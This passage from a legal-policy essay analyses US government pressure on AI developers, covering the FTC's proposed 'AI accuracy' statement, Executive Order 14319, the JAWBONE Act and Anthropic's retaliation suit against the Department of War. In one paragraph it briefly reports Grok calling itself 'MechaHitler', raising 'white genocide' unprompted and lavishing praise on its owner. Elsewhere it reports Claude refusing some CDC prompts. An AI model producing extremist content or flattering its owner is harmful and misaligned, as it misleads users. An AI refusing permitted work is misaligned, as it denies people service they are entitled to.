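*Murthy* leaves AI developers much better placed than users to challenge official pressure in court. A developer that receives a threatening letter can show a court the letter and the cost of responding. A user may notice only that a chatbot ranks presidents differently from last month. The developer could have released a new model or rewritten its system prompt, or the chatbot could have given a different answer on a second attempt. Saved copies of both answers would show the change, but not that an official caused it.

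A user would also need to show a personal injury. The *Murthy* majority accepted that people can sue over speech they were prevented from hearing, but only if they have a "concrete, specific connection to the speaker". Someone who pays for a chatbot and asks it a question arguably has a closer connection than someone who wants to read strangers' posts. But this argument depends on whether a chatbot's answer has a speaker at all, which is unsettled.

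People outside the company can still win when officials name their target. Vullo's alleged threats weren't made to the NRA either, but she had singled it out. In October 2025, Pam Bondi, then US attorney general, demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting immigration enforcement activity, and Apple complied. EFF has represented the app's creator, Joshua Aaron. In April 2026, Techdirt reported a court ruling that Bondi had violated the First Amendment by demanding that platforms censor speech and bragging about it on Fox News. When an official publicly takes credit for a removal, that provides much of the evidence of causation that the *Murthy* plaintiffs lacked.

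### Missouri's letters to AI companies

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about chatbots that had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey called the ranking "objectively" wrong, citing Trump's decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem, the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states, and Trump's Jewish relatives. He suggested that the companies might be misleading consumers and demanded internal records on how they shaped such answers. FIRE describes the letter to OpenAI as a threat to investigate.

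Three of the *Vullo* factors favour the companies. Bailey enforced Missouri's consumer-protection law, so he had power over them. He raised the possibility of an investigation, and his wording was accusatory. Less is known about how the companies took the letters. FIRE thinks the letters put considerable pressure on OpenAI to revise its answers, but offers no evidence that OpenAI revised them.

Bailey's best defence is that an attorney general may ask a company to substantiate its advertising claims. If a developer promises a neutral product, a letter asking how it achieves neutrality is an ordinary first step. But Bailey's evidence of deception was an opinion he disliked. Someone ranking presidents on antisemitism might weigh the embassy move and the Abraham Accords, but those facts do not make one ranking correct. FIRE argues that Bailey was using a law meant for faulty toasters and false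 advertising to censor political speech. It also notes that he had represented Missouri in *Murthy*, where the state accused federal officials of doing much the same thing to social media companies.

A court might have found a challenge to the letters premature. In 2022 the federal appeals court in California dismissed Twitter's suit against an investigation by the Texas attorney general on that ground, because Twitter could refuse the state's demand for documents without penalty until a court enforced it. Three years later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld an injunction against another Texas investigation, of the liberal watchdog Media Matters, which had shown that the inquiry was already deterring its reporting. An AI company would therefore have a stronger case if it could show that it had changed or withheld answers because of the letters. Few companies would want to give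 a court that evidence, because their customers would also learn that they had yielded to political pressure.

Bailey has since left office and never sued.

### The FTC's proposal

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed applying a similar theory nationwide. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) interprets Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their decisions.

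The FTC reasons that AI companies market their systems as tools that aim to give the best possible answer, so users expect a system to pursue the goal they set. If the developer secretly steers it toward an ideological goal instead, users don't get what they expected. The agency suggests several possible motives, including public pressure, employees' politics, a wish to correct "historical injustices" and an attempt to comply with Colorado's AI law, but considers the motive irrelevant to whether the company deceived anyone. The theory concerns deliberate steering rather than a model's ordinary factual mistakes, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC seeks comment on proposed policy statement addressing AI accuracy* (2026).

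To avoid liability, a company would have to disclose that its model puts other objectives ahead of what users request or expect, and the disclaimer would have to be more prominent the further the model departs from those expectations. The FTC does not provide any wording or specify how much disclosure is enough.

These terms could cover common safety training. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reported that companies training chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses might violate Section 5. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Michael Lawler, a Republican, asked the FTC to exempt work that prevents discrimination against legally protected groups.

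The proposal drew more than 300 comments, most of them critical, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*. Conservative and libertarian groups were among the critics. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026) warned against turning the FTC into a "Federal Truth Commission". The comment period closed on July 31. A month later, the FTC's Federal Register entry still described the statement as proposed, and the agency has not announced a final version since.

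### Is the proposal jawboning?

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation call the proposal "textbook jawboning". They cite *Bantam Books* to argue that a government body can censor through statements with no legal force. The FTC admits in a footnote that the exact line of what counts as bias "may be difficult to draw". Because the line is unclear and an investigation is expensive even for a company that eventually wins, a cautious developer may change its model to stay well away from it. The agency would then get the answers it prefers without defending its theory in court.

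The joint commenters also expect selective enforcement. They list times when xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler", brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations and lavished praise on Elon Musk, xAI's owner. The FTC took no action on any of them. By contrast, President Trump has called Anthropic, the developer of Claude, a "radical left, woke company" during a dispute over federal contracts. CyberScoop found that Anthropic appears more than half a dozen times in the proposal's footnotes, many of which present it as an example of ideological bias. Grok appears only in a quotation from its advertising.

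This comparison would matter if the FTC brought a case, because uneven treatment helped make the NRA's allegations plausible in *Vullo*. For now, it supports a prediction about enforcement but doesn't prove coercion. The joint commenters also suggest, less convincingly, that Meta loosened its rules on anti-LGBTQ slurs in response to an FTC inquiry into alleged censorship by technology companies. Meta announced that change in January 2025, before the inquiry began in February, so the inquiry can't have been the cause. Meta may have been responding to the incoming administration more generally.

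The four factors give a mixed result. The FTC has power over AI companies and warns them that they may be breaking the law. But it addressed the whole industry in public, invited criticism, and did not demand that anyone change a particular answer. Regulators routinely explain how they interpret the statutes they enforce, and companies usually want them to. By contrast, Rhode Island's commission listed individual books and sent police to follow up. A private letter from the FTC telling Anthropic to change Claude's answers on immigration would be much closer to *Bantam Books* than the proposal is.

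Recent rulings could offer some encouragement to a company under investigation. According to Techdirt, a federal court held in May 2026 that an FTC investigation of a transgender health nonprofit violated the First Amendment. The FTC sued the nonprofit anyway the following month.

### What buyers expect

America First Legal, a conservative group founded by White House adviser Stephen Miller, urged the FTC to adopt the proposal "in full". It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have trained their models to treat progressive values as neutral truths. It says their advertising is misleading because someone who buys a product advertised as useful and reliable would not expect it to take overwhelmingly liberal positions. On this view, the government is only holding companies to their own advertising claims, as it would with any other product.

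The argument has some force because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, even when the product itself is speech. A publisher may print almost any theory about diabetes, but it may not falsely advertise that scientists have proved the theory works. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, a submission from a technology policy think tank, accept this principle and cite a case in which a court found that the publisher of a diabetes book had done this. The publisher had also claimed that the method had "nothing to do with changing your diet", although part of it was about diet. The court could check both claims without deciding whether the book's medical theory was right.

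Szóka and colleagues argue that political neutrality is different, because the FTC could not test a promise of neutrality without judging the politics of a chatbot's answers. In 2004 the activist group MoveOn asked the agency to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced". Timothy Muris, the chairman at the time, declined because he saw no way to evaluate the complaint without evaluating the news itself. His decision does not bind the current FTC, but his reasoning seems to apply to chatbots as well as television channels.

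They also consider much of the marketing too vague to be deceptive. The FTC quotes OpenAI's statement that it is working to make AI "more useful and reliable" and xAI's description of Grok as "truth-seeking". Courts generally treat such language as puffery, or boasts that nobody could prove or disprove. In 2020 the federal appeals court in California rejected a false-advertising claim by PragerU, a conservative media group, over YouTube's statements about free expression. It held that lines such as "everyone deserves to have a voice" were puffery or opinion.

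America First Legal's case depends on what ordinary buyers believe, and the FTC offers little evidence of that. The agency cites Anthropic's finding that users checked important facts and claims in 8.7% of conversations, and infers that most people trust the system to pursue their objectives. Szóka and colleagues reply that users may simply be busy or lazy. A survey asking people what political slant they expect from a chatbot would be much better evidence, and the agency could commission one. In a separate comment published by TechFreedom, Sayyed (2026) supports several parts of the proposal as sound consumer-protection law but objects that the FTC presumes what consumers expect without the evidence its own 1983 policy on deception calls for.

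Szóka and colleagues object that the disclaimer would force a company to declare that its model is not designed to give the best answer. A developer that trains a model to avoid stereotypes probably believes this makes the answers better. The disclaimer would therefore make the developer endorse the government's side of a political argument, so in their view the lenient *Zauderer* standard would not apply. The FTC could reply that nobody has to use the disclaimer, since a company can change its advertising instead. But the agency also relies on promises it considers implicit in selling an AI system as a problem-solving tool, and a company cannot easily withdraw promises it never stated.

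AI companies are still subject to ordinary false-advertising law. The joint commenters want the proposal withdrawn, but they approve of the FTC's cases against companies that exaggerated the accuracy of an AI-text detector, the performance of a weapons scanner or a chatbot's ability to replace a lawyer. The same law could apply to a specific political claim. If a developer advertised that it gave its chatbot no instructions about candidates, while its system prompt told the model to favour one of them, the FTC could prove the deception from the prompt without deciding which candidate deserved to be favoured.

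### Proposed rights to sue

Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the JAWBONE Act in June 2026 to make jawboning cases easier to bring. The bill would cover pressure on broadcasters, online platforms and providers of AI systems that generate speech. The findings in the U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026) declare that all of them have a right to "independent editorial judgement". FIRE, the ACLU and CDT support the bill, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights*.

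The bill would let victims sue a federal agency or employee for coercing, or trying to coerce, one of these companies into adding, changing or removing speech. AEI's *The JAWBONE Act* explains that they could seek damages, an injunction and legal fees, and could win even if the company refused to give in. Agencies would also have to send Congress certain communications with the companies.

Representative Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Preventing AI Censorship Act in the House on June 11. According to *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (2026), the bill would let an injured citizen sue a federal employee who pressed an AI provider to change answers or training data because of the viewpoint they expressed. It would also cover pressure to restrict someone's access because of their politics, or to hand over their prompts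 so that the government could penalise lawful expression.

The JAWBONE Act targets coercion, as *Vullo* does, but Hageman's bill also applies to an employee who "encourages" a provider to make such a change. The Constitution usually allows that encouragement. Under Hageman's bill, a user could sue a federal health official for asking a developer to stop its chatbot promoting a false cure, if the user described the cure as a viewpoint. EFF welcomed the JAWBONE Act but warned that treating every government contact as coercion would discourage useful exchanges of information.

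Neither bill would have helped the companies that received Bailey's letters, because both cover only federal officials. They also cannot remove the main obstacle in *Murthy*, standing, because the Constitution requires it. A user whose chatbot's answers changed would still have to show that an official caused the change. The JAWBONE Act's reporting rule might help the user do so by revealing the relevant messages. FIRE proposes a broader rule in its model bill, the SMART Act, which would require federal officials to disclose their communications with online services, including chatbots, about moderating content.

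Cruz and Wyden introduced the JAWBONE Act in the Senate, which referred it to committee, and Hageman introduced her bill in the House. Both bills, like the Blackburn draft, will lapse when the current Congress ends unless they become law first.

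## What may the government demand as a buyer of AI?

When the government buys AI for its own use, it can set terms that it could not impose by law on every developer. An agency can require by contract that its chatbot explain benefits in plain English and stay out of party politics. The First Amendment still limits what the agency may demand of the contractor's other work and how it may treat a contractor whose opinions it dislikes.

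### Three Supreme Court cases on public money

In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), federal rules barred family-planning clinics from counselling patients about abortion in projects that received certain federal funds. The Supreme Court upheld the rules 5–4, reasoning that the government may pay for one activity without paying for the alternative. The clinics could still discuss abortion with patients if they kept that work physically and financially separate from the funded project.

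*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) reached the opposite result. Congress had offered money to groups fighting HIV/AIDS worldwide, on condition that each adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Court struck down the condition 6–2, because a group that made this pledge could not contradict it in work it paid for privately. Chief Justice Roberts distinguished conditions that define what the government is funding from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the programme. He conceded that the line is hard to draw, since officials can describe almost any condition as part of the programme.

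The third case, *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), concerned punishment for a contractor's speech. Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for a Kansas county and often criticised its commissioners, who voted to end his contract. The Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from retaliation for speaking on public matters, though judges must weigh that right against the government's interests as a customer. The government also wins if it would have ended the contract regardless of the speech. The Court left open whether a company bidding for its first contract has the same protection.

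*Rust* and *Alliance for Open Society* both involved grants. An agency buying a chatbot for its own staff has, if anything, a stronger claim to control the answers, because its staff have to use them.

### The 2025 order

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), directs agencies to buy only large language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and indicates uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means it does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

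The order gives five examples of concepts that DEI brings into AI: systemic racism, intersectionality, unconscious bias, critical race theory and "transgenderism". It names no conservative idea. Its examples of the problem include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. *Trump is targeting 'woke AI.' Here's what that means* (Oremus, 2025) reports that Google apologised in 2024 for similar images from its Gemini model and said they were an accidental result of trying to appeal to users around the world.

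The exception for judgments that users can see lets vendors satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. On this reading, a developer could keep an ideological judgment in its model as long as it told the buyer. Agencies should avoid asking for model weights, the numerical values a model learns in training.

Under the order, the government should be "hesitant" to regulate how commercial AI models work outside procurement. The order's penalties are contractual. A vendor that breaks the terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time must pay for its system's removal. Senator Blackburn's draft bill would write the order into statute.

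### What vendors have to document

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend money, filled in the details that December. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to put the two principles into every new contract for a language model. Agencies should also amend existing contracts where practicable, before extending them at the latest. The guidance exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It lapses after two years unless OMB renews it.

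Every vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, user guides and a model card or similar summary, which often covers training, known risks and test scores. Vendors must also give agency staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. These requirements don't include a test for political bias.

An agency that wants more assurance may ask for system prompts, details of content filters, and any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign regulator. It may also ask for the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests. OMB's example is testing pairs of prompts on political topics, such as requests for speeches for and against gun control.

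This optional request is the closest the federal purchasing rules come to a political-bias audit, and the vendor does the testing itself. Hickok (2026) criticised OMB in *Lawfare* for allowing self-evaluation and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation intrudes less on a developer's editorial choices than an outside inspection would. But an official still decides whether a particular answer was ideological, because agencies must be able to end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. To make that possible, agencies must identify the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment.

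The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, has been drafting a standard AI clause. It published *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) in March and a revised version on June 17, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The revision, still a proposal that summer, covers how contractors protect government data. It also softens the financial threat in the 2025 order. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) notes that the revision caps what a vendor could owe for removing a system and requires written notice and a chance to fix the problem before the government ends a contract for cause. GSA also retreated from an earlier demand for a licence to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose".

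### The dispute over the order

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF criticize the order, but they wrote in their comment to the FTC that it "may well be permissible" for models the government itself buys. EFF accepts that agencies may choose services that reflect the government's own views, but it objects to the use of contracts to influence which services and information the public can get.

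Samir Jain of CDT argues that the order is not neutral, because it rules out certain left-leaning views and no right-leaning ones. He told Oremus he suspected that officials would call any information about transgender care "woke". CDT also called neutrality an "impossible, vague standard" that the administration could use for its own ends, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*. This one-sidedness does not make the order unconstitutional for the government's own tools, since the programme in *Rust* also took one side of a political dispute. Jain accepts that the government may set standards related to how it will use a product. The imbalance would matter much more if officials applied the list to what a company offers everyone else.

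Supporters see the government as a customer insisting on a reliable product. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who helped design the order, told reporters that contracts would hold vendors to a standard of truthfulness. Some evidence supports the worry about political slant. Fabio Motoki and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, answered political questionnaires much as the average Democrat would. Motoki cautioned that measuring a chatbot's political leanings is not straightforward, and that OpenAI's tools come closer to Republican views on some subjects, such as American military supremacy.

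Some observers who had feared a harsher order were relieved. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a right-leaning nonprofit, expected companies to find it "straightforward to comply with". Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI disliked the "woke AI" label but called the text "pretty reasonable", because it allows for technical difficulty and lets companies comply through disclosure. His approval depended on how the order was enforced, and he thought it would set a bad precedent if enforcement turned into ideological pressure.

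R Street, a free-market think tank, thinks the order is unlikely to conflict with the First Amendment because it does not directly regulate how companies build or use language models. It still opposes letting officials define ideological bias, even for contracts, because each administration could target different speech. Greg Lukianoff, FIRE's president, also thinks the problem arises when the government decides what such principles mean in practice.

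The defenders have the better argument about the order's text, at least for models that only the government uses. But most developers also sell to the public.

### One model, two kinds of customer

Suppose a developer sells the same chatbot to the Department of Labor and to the public. When someone asks why a firm hires few women, the chatbot presents unconscious bias as a well-supported explanation. A department employee reports the answer as a violation, and the department asks the developer for a correction.

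The developer could build a separate version for the department. The cheapest way is to add instructions only to the department's copy, and OMB's guidance lists this kind of customisation among the features an agency may ask about. But if the answer comes from post-training, added instructions may not change it reliably, and the developer may have to train and test another model.

Anthropic has offered Claude Gov, a separate set of models for national security users, since March 2025. But the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude that year and found that it refused some prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its commercial partners to make the model suitable for the agency's work.

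Alternatively, the developer could retrain the shared model and give everyone the new answer. The Brennan Center's *How Trump’s AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) warns that a student researching climate change with ChatGPT would probably get much the same answers as an Environmental Protection Agency employee reviewing grant applications.

A contract term that covers only the department's copy looks like the rule in *Rust*, because the developer can keep its public chatbot as it is, just as the clinics could keep a separate counselling service. A term requiring the developer to change the public version, or to certify that none of its products reflects DEI, would look like the pledge in *Alliance for Open Society*, because it would control speech the department isn't buying.

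The case is harder when a developer changes the public version only to save money. EFF considers such spillover a reason to object to the order. A court would probably see a business decision rather than a government condition, especially since the clinics in *Rust* also had to pay to keep their services separate. The developer would have a stronger claim if a separate version were impractical or if the department refused to accept one.

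The order's wording gives the developer some support because it covers how companies develop a model as well as the output federal employees receive, and a model shared by the government and the public has only one development process. But a developer that can comply by disclosing its judgments doesn't have to retrain the model, so it is difficult to argue that the contract forced a change on the public.

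Officials could still use the condition to control speech outside the contract. The Brennan Center asks what would happen if a public chatbot's answer offended the administration and went viral. If officials threatened to cancel the developer's contracts unless it changed that chatbot, they would be using federal money to control speech the government wasn't buying. The threat could also count as coercion under *Vullo*.

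The centre points to two earlier disputes, neither of which ended in a judgment on retaliation. In 2025 President Trump threatened SpaceX's federal contracts after falling out with Elon Musk, then backed down. In 2019 Amazon sued over a $10 billion military cloud contract that went to Microsoft, alleging retaliation for coverage of Trump in the *Washington Post*, which Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, owns. The court dismissed the suit after the Pentagon drew up a new contract and gave Amazon part of it.

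### *Anthropic v. Department of War*

Courts have since ruled on a retaliation claim by Anthropic, an AI contractor. Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, had disagreed about how the military could use Claude. The case did not concern a bias audit or the 2025 order.

Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to replace all its limits with permission for "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26.

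The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The department also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for companies whose products might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Trump called the company "woke", and a department memo warned that its models could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". But the memo's warning was about interference with military operations, and neither side asked a court to decide whether Claude favours a political party.

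The department relied on two statutes that send challenges to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. In both, it argued that the government was punishing it for protected speech. FIRE, EFF, the Cato Institute and two other groups supported the company, including in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in California. The ACLU and CDT filed their own brief in Washington.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26. She called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on its First Amendment claim and most of its others.

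Lin found that Amodei's public statements about military AI were protected speech and that they substantially motivated the sanctions. The department's memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have acted over the contract terms alone. Lin rejected this because the company's limits had been in place for two years, during which the department praised Claude and granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. The first mention of a supply-chain risk came only after the dispute became public.

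She also held that the balancing test in *Umbehr* did not apply, because the government had gone beyond ending a contract, as a customer might, and had used its power to ban the company from every agency and order other businesses to avoid it. In her view, the government would have lost under that test too, because the sanctions went far beyond any security need it had shown. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

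The ruling did not decide Anthropic's separate claim of viewpoint discrimination, which would have been more relevant to the 2025 order. It also left open whether a company's limits on how its technology is used are themselves protected speech, as EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) acknowledges.

The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation before it, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control of military purchasing during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On September 25 it upheld the designation 2–1, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's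 *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The two courts disagreed about the government's motive. The headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes the designation to the company's rejection of contract terms, not its speech. The same question of motive would arise if a developer refused a neutrality clause and criticised it in public. An agency may buy elsewhere after the refusal, but the developer could claim retaliation if the agency punished it for the criticism.

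Neither case is necessarily over. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's August ruling. The government's appeal of her March injunction was already on hold while the judges in Washington decided their case. Claude remains excluded from the department's supply chain under the designation those judges upheld.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, faults the majority for relying on a dictionary to interpret the statute when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The court had not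 ruled on the request when Morse wrote on November 20.
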